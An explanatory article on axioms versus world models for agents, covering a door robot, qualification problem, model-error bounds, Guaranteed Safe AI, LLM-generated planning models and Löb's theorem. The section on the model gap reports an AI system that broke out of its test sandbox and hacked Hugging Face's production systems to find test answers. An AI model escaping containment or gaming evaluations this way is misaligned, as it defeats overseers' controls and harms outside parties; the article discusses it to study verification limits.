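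Some of the theorems we proved from A1 are now false too, such as the theorem that the robot passes through the door at least once in any four successive steps. The theorem that its long-run average reward is at least 1/4 is still true, because the average is 8/13. We can't tell from the original proof which theorems are still true, so we have to look for a proof from weaker axioms. For the reward bound, it is enough to assume that the robot needs at most three pushes per opening on average, and it actually needs 1.25.

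A robot that reasons from A1 has a worse problem when the third push fails. It derives Open(3) from its axioms, while its sensor reports ¬Open(3). Let X be any sentence, such as "the robot passes at every step".

1. Open(3) is a theorem, so "Open(3) or X" is a theorem as well.
2. ¬Open(3) rules out the first alternative, so X follows.

The same two steps prove ¬X. Logicians call this explosion, and it is why Birnbaum worried about agents with conflicting beliefs. A robot that gives up A1 at once, as Kowalski recommended, avoids this, but it must first notice the contradiction.

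We can interpret "approximately true" by giving each premise a probability and defining its uncertainty as one minus that probability. The uncertainty of a conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Adams and Levine showed in 1975 that it can equal that sum if the inference needs every premise. A1 has an uncertainty of 1 as a claim about an endless run, so we have to split it into one premise for each closed spell, each with an uncertainty of 0.008. A conclusion that depends on ten spells then has an uncertainty of at most 0.08. With 125 spells, the sum reaches 1 and the bound is useless. The failures are independent here, so the probability that the door opens within three pushes in all 125 spells is 0.992^125, or about 0.37.

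Nearly true premises are therefore fairly safe in short arguments but unsafe in long ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* counts this kind of reasoning as part of deductive logic, so an axiomatiser can use it without giving up deductive proof.

### The qualification problem

These probabilities deal with a failure we have already thought of, but McCarthy drew attention to failures that nobody has thought of. Consider the rule that if people board a boat on one shore, propel it to the other and get out, they will be on the other shore. The rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. We can add these exceptions, but a critic can always find another, such as a passing hawk dropping something that blocks the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. It concerns all the conditions an action needs to work, whereas the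 frame problem concerns what the action leaves unchanged. Axiom A2 has the same weakness, since the robot won't pass through an open door if its battery is flat or somebody is in the way.

McCarthy wanted to state that the boat works unless something prevents it, and then to assume that nothing does. For the door, we can add an abnormality predicate, Ab(t), and weaken A1: if the robot pushes the closed door three times from step t onwards, either the door opens or Ab(t) is true. Under circumscription, which minimises abnormalities, the robot draws the same conclusions as before until something goes wrong. If three pushes from step 0 onwards fail, Ab(0) must be true, so there is no contradiction, and the robot still expects later attempts to succeed. This is a form of default reasoning, in which a reasoner draws conclusions about the normal case and withdraws them when new facts conflict.

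However, these conclusions are no longer proofs. McCarthy described them as conjectures and admitted that they sometimes introduce inconsistency. Circumscription also ignores how often abnormalities occur. For our door, predicting that the next closed spell will be normal is right 99.2% of the time. But circumscription predicts that every later spell will be normal, which is almost certainly false. It would still predict a normal spell after a hundred abnormal ones in a row.

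Klassen (2021), in *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, counts abnormalities to rank situations by plausibility. In one example, an agent reaches for a coffee cup and then senses that its hand is empty. Perhaps its grip failed, somebody else took the cup first, or the cup was never there. The agent first believes the most plausible explanation, that its grip failed. When it senses that the cup isn't on the table either, it concludes that somebody took it. Klassen suggests that this goes some way towards answering the criticism that logical systems are "brittle". But the axiomatiser has to provide for the less plausible explanations in advance, because an agent whose axioms don't allow for other people can't conclude that one of them took the cup.

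Default reasoning can also work alongside probabilities. *A Refinement-Based Architecture for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning in Robotics* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that fetches books. It assumes by default that a textbook is in the main library and, failing that, in the auxiliary library. A POMDP guides its search within a room, and once the probability of a statement passes a high threshold, such as 0.9, the logical part of the system treats the statement as certain. Sridharan and colleagues chose a logic with defaults because a mistaken commitment in ordinary first-order logic can cause a failure from which the robot never recovers.

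Rounding up to certainty also causes a problem when beliefs are combined. Klassen points out that an agent that believes whatever has a probability above a threshold may believe P and believe Q without believing "P and Q". With a threshold of 0.9, our robot would believe of each of the next 14 closed spells that the door will open within three pushes. The probability that it opens in time in all 14 is only about 0.89, so a logician who combines these beliefs reaches a conclusion that falls below the robot's threshold.

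We can avoid this by keeping a probability attached to every sentence, as Poole's system in effect does. But then we have to find the probabilities. Klassen notes that relevant data may be missing and that people find it hard to put numbers on their beliefs. The probabilities also cover only the outcomes somebody has included.

### A wrong number in the model

A small error in a world model can cause a large error in some answers, despite world models' reputation for degrading gracefully. Suppose our model has pushes succeeding with probability 0.8 when the true figure is 0.7. The real door is open for 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 7/12 of the time, so the robot's average reward is about 0.583 instead of the 0.615 we calculated. But the true probability of three failures at the start of a closed spell is 0.027, more than triple the 0.008 we would calculate from the model.

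We can work out why the average changes so little. In the model, a robot that starts at an open door earns 10/13 more in total than one that starts at a closed door. A push on the real door is 0.1 less likely to open it, so each push lowers the robot's expected total by 0.1 × 10/13 = 1/13 compared with the model. The real door is closed 5/12 of the time, so the average falls by 5/12 × 1/13, or about 0.032.

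A theorem in Ortner (2024), in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes*, turns this reasoning into a general bound. Let s be the difference in total reward between the best and worst starting states in the model, which is 10/13 here. For each state, we find how much probability we would have to move between the possible next states to correct the model, and call the largest of these amounts d. For the door, d is 0.1. If the model has only one closed class, then:

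|real average − model's average| ≤ d × s

This gives a bound of 1/13, about 0.077, for the door. The true error is less than half of this, because the bound allows for the full error at every step, while our model is wrong only when the door is closed.

The best-known result of this kind, the simulation lemma, concerns discounted rewards. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t times its size, where γ is less than 1, and the value of a state is the expected total of these discounted rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misstates them by at most e, the lemma gives:

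|real value − model's value| ≤ e/(1 − γ) + γd/(1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is often far too pessimistic, and proved a bound that nobody can improve without further assumptions:

|real value − model's value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − d))

With γ = 0.9, no state can have a value above 10. For the door, e is 0 and d is 0.1, so the original lemma allows an error of up to 9 and the improved bound allows about 4.7. The value of a closed door actually falls only from 5.67 to 5.34, so it degrades gracefully in this example, although the general bounds are too loose to guarantee that.

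Both bounds hold for every controller, including one chosen because it scores best in the model. Such a controller may score best because of the model's mistakes, but Lobel and Parr show that it falls short of the truly best controller by at most twice the bound. However, d is the largest error over all states and actions, so testing the model only in familiar states doesn't measure it.

An axiomatiser who writes the probability 0.8 into the axioms, as in DTGolog, gets the same small error, because the average reward changes gradually with this probability whether we write it in a sentence or in a table.

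### A missing outcome

Now suppose each push works with probability 0.8, fails harmlessly with probability 0.199, and jams the door forever with probability 0.001. If our model leaves out the jam, d is only 0.001, a hundredth of the previous error. But the real long-run average is 0 instead of 8/13, as it was 0 for the door handle that any push could break.

The robot does well for quite a long time before the door jams. On average it makes 1,000 pushes, of which 800 work, and it passes through the door twice after each success. It therefore runs for about 2,600 steps and earns a reward of about 1,600 before the jam.

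Ortner's bound doesn't help with this calculation. If we add a jammed state to the original model, the model has two closed classes, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem does apply if we start from the true chain, because its only closed class is the jammed door. The difference in total reward between the best and worst starting states is then about 1,602, so the bound is 0.001 × 1,602, or about 1.6. That is too large to be informative, since no average reward can exceed 1.

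Discounting the rewards makes the loss much smaller. If γ is 0.99, which is like ending each run with probability 0.01 after every step, adding the jam lowers the value of a closed door only from 61.1 to 58.8. The model without the jam is adequate for a robot that will work for about a hundred steps, but useless for one that has to work indefinitely. Lobel and Parr's worst case has the same form. The model has a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the real process can move from that state into one that gives no reward and has no way out.

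Models therefore also have a qualification problem. Someone who has never thought of a jam will leave it out of a transition table as easily as out of a list of axioms. Good predictions will not reveal the omission, because the model's next-step probabilities are never off by more than 0.001. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, reaches the same general conclusion, that we cannot infer safety from predictive accuracy alone.

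### Testing the description against observation

If we prove a guarantee from axioms, every axiom in the proof must be true throughout the period the guarantee covers. If we calculate it from a model instead, the model must be close to the world in every respect that affects the result. Observations test these requirements differently.

If the sensor is reliable, three failed pushes in a row refute A1. Success is much weaker evidence. After 373 closed spells without a violation, we could be 95% confident only that violations occur in fewer than 0.8% of spells. The Markov chain is harder to refute because it gives every sequence of successes and failures some probability, so observations can only make it look unlikely. About 300 pushes are usually enough to tell a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.7, since we would expect about 240 successes at the first rate and 210 at the second. We would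 need about 3,000 pushes without a jam to rule out a jamming probability of 0.001 with 95% confidence, and we would know to make that many only if we had already considered that jams might happen.

The agent's experience may also be a biased sample. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that cannot represent any model that fits the world. Such an agent can settle into behaviour that produces only data supporting its mistaken model. Similarly, a robot that wrongly believes the door hardly ever opens will take another route, so it will never make the pushes that would correct its belief.

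We can make a description safer by making it less specific. The interval MDP, for example, is exactly true of both the 0.7 door and the 0.8 door, not just approximately true, so the axiomatiser and the modeller need the same thing from it. But if we also allow a jamming probability of up to 0.001, the guaranteed long-run average drops from 0.5 to 0.

Another precaution is to watch for signs that the description has failed. Suppose the robot raises an alarm after six failed pushes in a row. If the 0.8 model is right, a false alarm occurs about once in 50,000 steps. If the door jams, the alarm sounds within six pushes, and the robot can call for a repair or take another route. This works well for a jammed door but not for a failure that does irreversible harm the first time.

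### Safety guarantees for AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving powerful AI systems guarantees of this kind. Joseph Halpern, who co-wrote the manifesto for model checking, also co-wrote this paper. The proposal has three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least bounds the probability that it does. The world model can range from a simulator that experts cannot inspect to a model proven to simplify the laws of physics correctly.

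Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000.

The main criticism is that nobody can establish a small enough ε for the real world. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points to the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the lander's software had no internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites figures suggesting that software accounts for only about 20% of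 the risk that a Mars mission fails. He expects formal verification to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argued that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

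Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, gave a better answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a model doesn't have to be precise as long as it includes everything that can really happen, as the interval MDP does for the two doors. Dickson had objected that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replied that we could instead reject any virus with a protein that can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. She accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

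A critic who commented on Ammann's article called it "risible" to claim that such broad models could be feasible and still useful, and added that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if we had a guarantee. The point about monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee is that the system is safe if the model covers the world, and a monitor tests that condition, as the alarm does for the door. The objection about breadth is the central one, because a model has to include whatever happens and still exclude disaster. In the door example, a single rare outcome made this impossible in the long run.

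Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, agree with the critics that nobody can prove a model is complete. They call the difference between the model and the world the "model gap", and connect it with McCarthy's qualification problem. A proof inside a model can't show that the model leaves nothing out, and the same problem arises for any larger model. They make an exception for closed problems, such as whether a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers correctly. A model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, though it still doesn't cover overheating.

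They also describe an AI system that found such a gap. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in the software that was supposed to isolate it. It reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The evaluators had assumed that the system was isolated. We can reasonably treat a door's failures as random, but a capable AI system may search for errors in our description, so an error that would hardly ever matter by chance can matter at once. To use the formula (1 − ε)^n safely, we would need a value of ε that holds even for a system looking for mistakes in the model.

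The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has supported work on these guarantees since 2024. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general AI models were improving faster than expected, and broadened its verification tools instead. Ammann, by then the programme's director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity.

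Software is a sensible place to start, because code is already a formal object, which leaves much less to model. Ammann cites seL4, an operating system core that engineers had proved correct. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the proof depends on the processor behaving as described, and a defective transistor would make that description false.

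## Where the description comes from

Somebody has to describe a door before anyone can prove or calculate anything about it, and then change the description when the door turns out to be more complicated. McCarthy thought AI would need descriptions that are much easier to change. In *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003), he called a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that we can conveniently modify a set of facts expressed in it to allow for new phenomena or changed circumstances. As test cases, he listed 19 variations on the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat.

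According to McCarthy, the simplest change is to add a formula, and the next simplest is to change the value of a parameter. Giving a predicate a new argument is a bigger change. For example, if we added a second door, we would have to change Open(t) to Open(d, t) and rewrite every axiom that mentions the door. Such changes are easy to make in English, provided the listener has ordinary background knowledge.

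### Adding a lock

Suppose we learn that the door has a lock. In the language of A1 to A3, we can add a predicate Locked(t) and an axiom stating that a closed, locked door stays closed:

∀t [(¬Open(t) ∧ Locked(t)) → ¬Open(t+1)]

We don't need to know who has the key or whether the door is locked now. We meant the new axiom only to add a lock, but it also limits how long anyone can keep the door locked. The robot pushes whenever the door is closed (A3), and one of any three successive pushes works (A1), so the four axioms together entail that the door is never closed and locked for three steps in a row.

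We could repair this by editing A1. If we had started with the weaker version of A1, in which three pushes open the door unless something is abnormal, we wouldn't have to edit anything. A door that stays locked for three steps would count as abnormal. So adding a sentence is as easy as McCarthy hoped only if the earlier sentences already allow for exceptions.

In the situation calculus, the successor state axiom for Open can stay as it is, and it already implies that turning a key doesn't move the door. We have to edit two preconditions, because a push can succeed only if the door is unlocked and can fail any number of times if it is locked. We also need axioms for the new actions of locking and unlocking.

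The Markov chain needs a third state and two new numbers. Let ℓ be the probability that the door locks when it shuts, and u the probability that somebody unlocks a locked door at any given step. With the plain controller, the chain becomes:

| Present state | Next: closed, locked | Next: closed, unlocked | Next: open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, locked | 1 − u | u | 0 |
| Closed, unlocked | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
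| Open | 0.5ℓ | 0.5(1 − ℓ) | 0.5 |

The robot still earns 2 per cycle on average, but each cycle now takes 3.25 + ℓ/u steps. If ℓ and u are both 0.1, the long-run average reward is 2/4.25, or about 0.47. If u is 0.01 instead, it is about 0.15. We can't get either number from "The door has a lock", so we have to find out or guess both before we can score the robot.

If we write the chain as a PRISM program instead of a table, adding the lock takes one new variable, one new command and changes to two old commands. Editing the situation calculus axioms takes about as much work. Their advantage is that we can add the lock before we know how often anyone uses it.

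Changing a description is easier than producing the first one. Van Benthem says of his graph of the six card deals that "there is no algorithm for producing it", and that more complex situations may require much more creativity. He finds a lot of art and very little science in how logicians build such models. He also complains that exercises in translating formulas into natural language mislead students into thinking that applying a formalism is routine. But no algorithm chooses the right axioms either. Van Benthem thinks the deeper test of a model is how well it can represent what happens next, such as player 2's question and player 1's answer. This is close to McCarthy's test for axioms.

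### Learning rules from examples

A computer can also search for a description that fits a record of what happened. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling did this in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2007) for a simulated robot gripper that stacks blocks. The gripper is unreliable, and the stacks sometimes fall over.

Their program learns rules that give an action, the conditions under which the rule applies, and a probability for each outcome. A rule for our door would be that pushing a closed door opens it with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing. Anything not listed in an outcome stays the same, so the current state and the outcome together determine the next state.

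The search begins with a single default rule that treats every change as unexplained noise. The program then tries many small edits, such as adding a rule or dropping a condition, and keeps the one that most improves the score. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the rules assign to the data, minus a penalty for long rules.

In one small example, the gripper tries three times to put a block on block B1. The first two times, another block is on B1, and the new block lands once on top of that block and once on the table. The third time, B1 is clear, and the new block lands on it. The score rises from −21 to about −4.6 as the program finds two rules. If something is on the target, the new block lands on that object or on the table, with probability 0.5 each. If the target is clear, the new block lands on it with probability 1. The program set the second rule's probability to 1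 from a single example, because the shortest rule that fits one event makes that event certain.

With up to 1,000 examples, the learned rules were good enough for planning. The aim was to build high stacks. A person directing the gripper earned an average reward of 16.2, compared with 9.2 for doing nothing, and the full system came close to the human score. It also invented useful predicates, including "clear", "in hand" and the height of a block, starting from little more than which object rests on which.

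The full system could also assign some probability to noise, an outcome that leaves the next state unspecified. When Pasula and colleagues removed this option, the rules had to account for every tumbling block, and the planner did about as badly as if it had done nothing. This is good evidence that a learned description benefits from being incomplete. But the planner needed a value for the unspecified states, so it used a guess of three quarters of the value of staying in the present state.

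The system also had to see the complete state of the world, which Pasula and colleagues called an "ultimately indefensible assumption".

### Language models that write world models

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about doors, keys and grids, so it can propose a plausible description from very few examples. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to build POMDPs. Their system, POMDP Coder, starts with ten human demonstrations and a list of the variables that make up a state, an action and an observation. The language model writes four short probabilistic programs, which generate the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards. A separate planner then uses these programs to choose actions.

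The system tests a program by measuring its coverage, the share of recorded outcomes that the program can produce. It shows the language model some of the outcomes that the program missed and asks for a better version, up to 25 times.

Curtis and colleagues compared this with three other uses of the same demonstrations: copying the demonstrated actions, estimating a table of probabilities by counting, and asking a language model directly for each action. POMDP Coder did at least as well as all three on two classic problems and five grid worlds. The programs for the effects of actions covered every held-out example in all seven. The programs for the starting state were less reliable. In a task with a locked door and a randomly placed key, they covered 88% of the training examples but only 24% of the held-out ones.

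Coverage is a weak test of a probability. A program in which pushes work half the time covers our door's history as well as one with the correct probability, 0.8. Coverage tests only which outcomes are possible, and these can also be specified by axioms without probabilities. Curtis and colleagues note that coverage can favour distributions that are too broad.

POMDP Coder also needs to know the hidden states after each episode, which is often impossible outside a simulator. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its system, Pinductor, keeps a collection of possible hidden states, uses the candidate program to update them, and compares the observations the program predicts with the real ones. A program scores well if the states that best fit the observations also predict them closely.

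With ten demonstrations and three practice episodes, Pinductor won 83% of episodes in a grid with lava and 80% in one with four rooms. Programs the language model wrote in response to a single request, without testing or repair, won only 8% and 5%, so its background knowledge was not enough without the data. Overall, Pinductor performed about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks and had 1,000 practice episodes.

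On an easy version of Minesweeper, Pinductor earned 0.68 and POMDP Coder 0.72, and both won 67% of games. But in a blocks world where the agent sees only one stack at a time, Pinductor won 60% of episodes and POMDP Coder won all of them. Six and colleagues traced part of this gap to the demonstrations, which didn't establish what the gripper does at the end of the row. Axioms could have left this behaviour unspecified, but a program has to specify it. When the researchers sent the same request fifty times, the language model wrote an exactly correct program for this world in only 36% of its replies.

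### Planning domains

Many other researchers ask language models to write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain lists the actions, with their preconditions and effects, and a separate problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A push that always works looks like this:

```
(:action push
  :precondition (not (open))
  :effect (open))
```

This resembles a precondition axiom and an effect axiom from the situation calculus. However, a planner treats any fact missing from the starting state as false, and assumes that any fact an effect doesn't mention stays the same. With these conventions, the two files fix a single transition system, so a planning domain is a world model in logical notation. If we read the same lines as ordinary axioms, they leave open whether a push also changes the door's colour.

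Translating only the goal is now fairly easy. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) found that six language models translated the informal goals of video game testers correctly more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%.

Writing the whole domain is harder. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an English description and the names of the actions, but not their preconditions or effects. Their system wrote both PDDL files, ran a planner and revised the files when something went wrong. Its plans solved 89.6% of 106 problems, while adaptations of two earlier systems for writing PDDL solved 45.3% and 34.9%. The same language model solved 74.5% when it planned without writing a domain.

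The advantage over direct planning depends on checking. PDDLCoder uses a language model to compare each plan with the English description, and without this step it solved only 68.9% of the problems. The largest loss was in a task about moving rings between pegs, where success fell from 93.3% to 40%. The generated domains often allowed the robot to take a ring from underneath another one, and the planner then found a plan that was valid under that rule.

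The choice of language model also mattered a great deal. Laule and colleagues tested six models with downloadable weights, and the weakest solved no problems. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than any of the six.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) in effect tested the elaboration tolerance of these systems. The researchers added one sentence to standard planning problems, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The added sentence roughly halved the success rate across four language models and four formal languages.

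One of the four languages was the temporal logic LTL, in which a whole problem is described by a list of formulas joined by "and". For a new constraint on actions, states or goals, the researchers could ask for one more formula and add it to the list. But they left out changes to the starting state, because the list already contained the old one and another formula could not cancel it. We had the same problem when we added a lock without editing A1.

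### Translating English into axioms

When language models translate single sentences into first-order logic, they sometimes choose the wrong quantifier, lose a "not" or add claims that the sentence doesn't make. A sentence may also have several correct translations. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, possibly a different one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

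Their system uses a hand-written English grammar to derive the possible readings of a sentence, then uses a prover to check whether the language model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If it can't complete the check, it gives no verdict. With feedback from this system, language models repaired 22.8% of faulty translations, up from 4.8%. When shown the closest acceptable reading, they repaired 62.6%.

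This check tests only whether a formula matches a sentence, so A1 could pass it by perfectly translating a false belief about the door. Six and colleagues instead tested their programs against observations. We could test axioms the same way, but Clark and Katz were asking a different question.

### The missing comparison

These results don't show whether language models are better at writing axioms or world models. Clark and Katz counted repaired sentences, Laule and colleagues counted successful plans, and Six and colleagues counted wins in small games. Huang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, because they used several formal languages on the same problems. But they scored only plans, so their scores didn't measure whether a description correctly left a question open.

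For a fair comparison, experimenters would give the same language model the same English description and logs in two trials, and ask for axioms in one and a probabilistic program in the other. They would then test the axioms and the program on the same questions, including some that the evidence doesn't settle, where the correct answer is "unknown". They would also add a fact such as the lock and count how many previously correct answers became wrong. Programs might be better for prediction and axioms for identifying what is unknown, but none of these experiments tested this.

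### Extracting a model from an agent

A description can also come from the behaviour of an already competent agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can work out approximately how such an agent's environment behaves by asking the agent to pursue various goals.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, that the agent always sees the state, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent is a deterministic controller that receives a goal as well as the history. Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

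To find out how often pushes work, we can offer the robot a choice between two goals. It can start by waiting, and succeed if at most k of the next ten pushes on the closed door work. Or it can start with an extra push that doesn't count, and succeed if more than k of the ten work. If the true probability is 0.8, more than seven pushes work with probability 0.68, and more than eight with probability 0.38. The best possible robot therefore starts with a push when k is 7 and waits when k is 8. From this switch we can infer, without observing the door, that about eight pushes in ten work.

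For a transition with true probability P, the error of the extracted estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an agent can handle goals with up to 101 sub-goals, but succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. For P = 0.8, the error is at most 0.08. Rare events are harder to recover. If a push jams the door with probability 0.001, the error bound is about 0.0045 even for a perfect agent with n = 101. That is larger than the probability itself, so the extracted model might omit the jam. If nobody can free the jammed door, the theorem doesn't apply, because the agent can no longer reach the other states.

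We also can't learn the probabilities from an agent that only pursues goals for the next step. If the goal is for the door to be open at the next step, pushing is the best action whether pushes work 10% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for all such goals while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state. But the agent must still be competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent does badly in the real environment, we can construct a mistaken world model in which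 the same behaviour looks good.

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. They concluded that no "model-free" route leads to general agents, but they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The probabilities could also be reconstructed from the behaviour of a huge table that listed the right action for every goal and history, or of an agent that proved theorems from axioms that stated the right probabilities. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer world models to axioms.

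It does limit how much a competent agent can leave unspecified. Suppose a robot knows only that pushes work with some fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and has to bet on whether more than 700 of the next 1,000 will work. For most probabilities in that range, betting on the wrong side would almost certainly lose. To do well at every goal of this kind, the robot needs a fairly precise figure, whether it stores that figure in a sentence or in a table.

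## Agents that are part of the world they describe

Axiom A3 describes the robot's own behaviour, which is to push whenever the door is closed. An engineer can use this axiom to prove things about the robot, but it causes trouble if the robot uses it to decide what to do. Suppose the door is closed and the robot is considering waiting instead of pushing. A3 implies that it will push. In first-order logic, "if S, then T" is true whenever S is false, so the axioms prove both "if the robot doesn't push, the door opens" and "if the robot doesn't push, the door stays closed". Neither sentence helps the robot decide whether to wait.

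An MDP avoids this problem by not specifying which action the robot takes. We can find out what waiting would do by looking up the row for waiting. But the MDP treats the robot's decisions as if they came from outside the world, even though the robot's computer is a physical object in the same building as the door.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about such agents, contrasts two characters. Alexei, a "dualistic" agent, is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. Emmy, an embedded agent, is playing real life, which contains her, so her action is itself a fact about the world. Like most research on embedded agents, the survey doesn't discuss the choice between axioms and models, but that choice makes a large difference to what goes wrong.

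### Five dollars or ten

One example in the survey has an agent, which is a program A, choose between $5 and $10. The world is a program U that pays out whatever A picks. The agent knows the source code of both programs. It spends a long time searching for proofs, from the axioms of arithmetic, of sentences of this form:

(A() = 5 → U() = x) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = y)

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. (Arithmetic can express facts about programs and proofs because we can encode both as numbers.) If the agent finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

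We would expect it to take the $10. But consider this sentence:

P: (A() = 5 → U() = 5) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

Let P be the statement "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0". Suppose the axioms prove P and the agent searches long enough to find the proof.

1. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the $5.
2. The world pays out 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of P is true as well.

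So if P is provable, it is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 lets us conclude from this that P is provable.

### Löb's theorem

Let □S mean that the axioms prove S. Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove □S → S, they also prove S. Since the agent's source code is known, we can carry out the three steps above within arithmetic to prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

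Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence that asserts its own provability. We can restate the question as whether a door opens if it is designed to open exactly when the axioms prove that it will. It does, although both answers seem consistent. The door's design gives □Open → Open, so by Löb's theorem the axioms prove Open, and the door opens. An article in the science review Inference explains why the theorem is surprising. If the axioms are sound, every sentence of the form □S → S is true, yet the axioms prove such a sentence only when they also prove S.

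The proof is short. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to □L → S.

1. If the axioms prove L, they prove □L → S. They also prove □L, because they can verify the proof of L, so they prove S. This reasoning can itself be carried out in arithmetic, so the axioms prove □L → □S.
2. We assumed that they prove □S → S, so they prove □L → S.
3. This is equivalent to L, so they prove L.
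4. They therefore prove □L, and by step 2 they prove S.

The agent's axioms are all true, and so is P, because the agent takes the $5. Its mistake is to treat "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10. Checking the proof more carefully wouldn't help. Benja Fallenstein first noticed this danger for updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent asks what follows from its own algorithm making a given choice. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from a malicious source, checks that it is valid, and ends up worse off by acting on it.

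### Repairs to the proof search

The argument assumes that if a misleading proof exists, the agent will act on it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that the agent needs to know a lot about its own search order to reason this way. If an agent acts on the first proof it finds and looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct sentence has a very short proof. But in a world that is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be shorter.

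Vladimir Nesov proposed a more reliable repair, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If the axioms are sound, it never finds such a proof, because finding one would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore never proves "if I take 10, I get 0" merely by proving that it won't take 10.

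Searching for the best outcome first has a similar effect. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that first asks whether any action provably leads to the best outcome, then the second best, and so on. Suppose it first tries to prove "if I take 5, I get 10". The axioms could prove this only by proving that the agent won't take 5. But an agent that found such a proof would take 5, so sound axioms don't prove it. The agent moves on to "if I take 10, I get 10", finds a proof, and takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proved that for agents that know their search order and never miss a proof, no other kind of order guarantees the best action.

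These repairs have several drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent that plays chicken deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The agents that he, Soares and Fallenstein analyse also need an oracle that can tell whether any given sentence has a proof, which no computer can do in general. The best-first search can also give wrong results for other programs. If a program always picks the worst of three options, the axioms prove that it won't pick the middle one, so they also prove that if it picks that option, it gets the best outcome. The search may therefore rank the middle option as best for that program.

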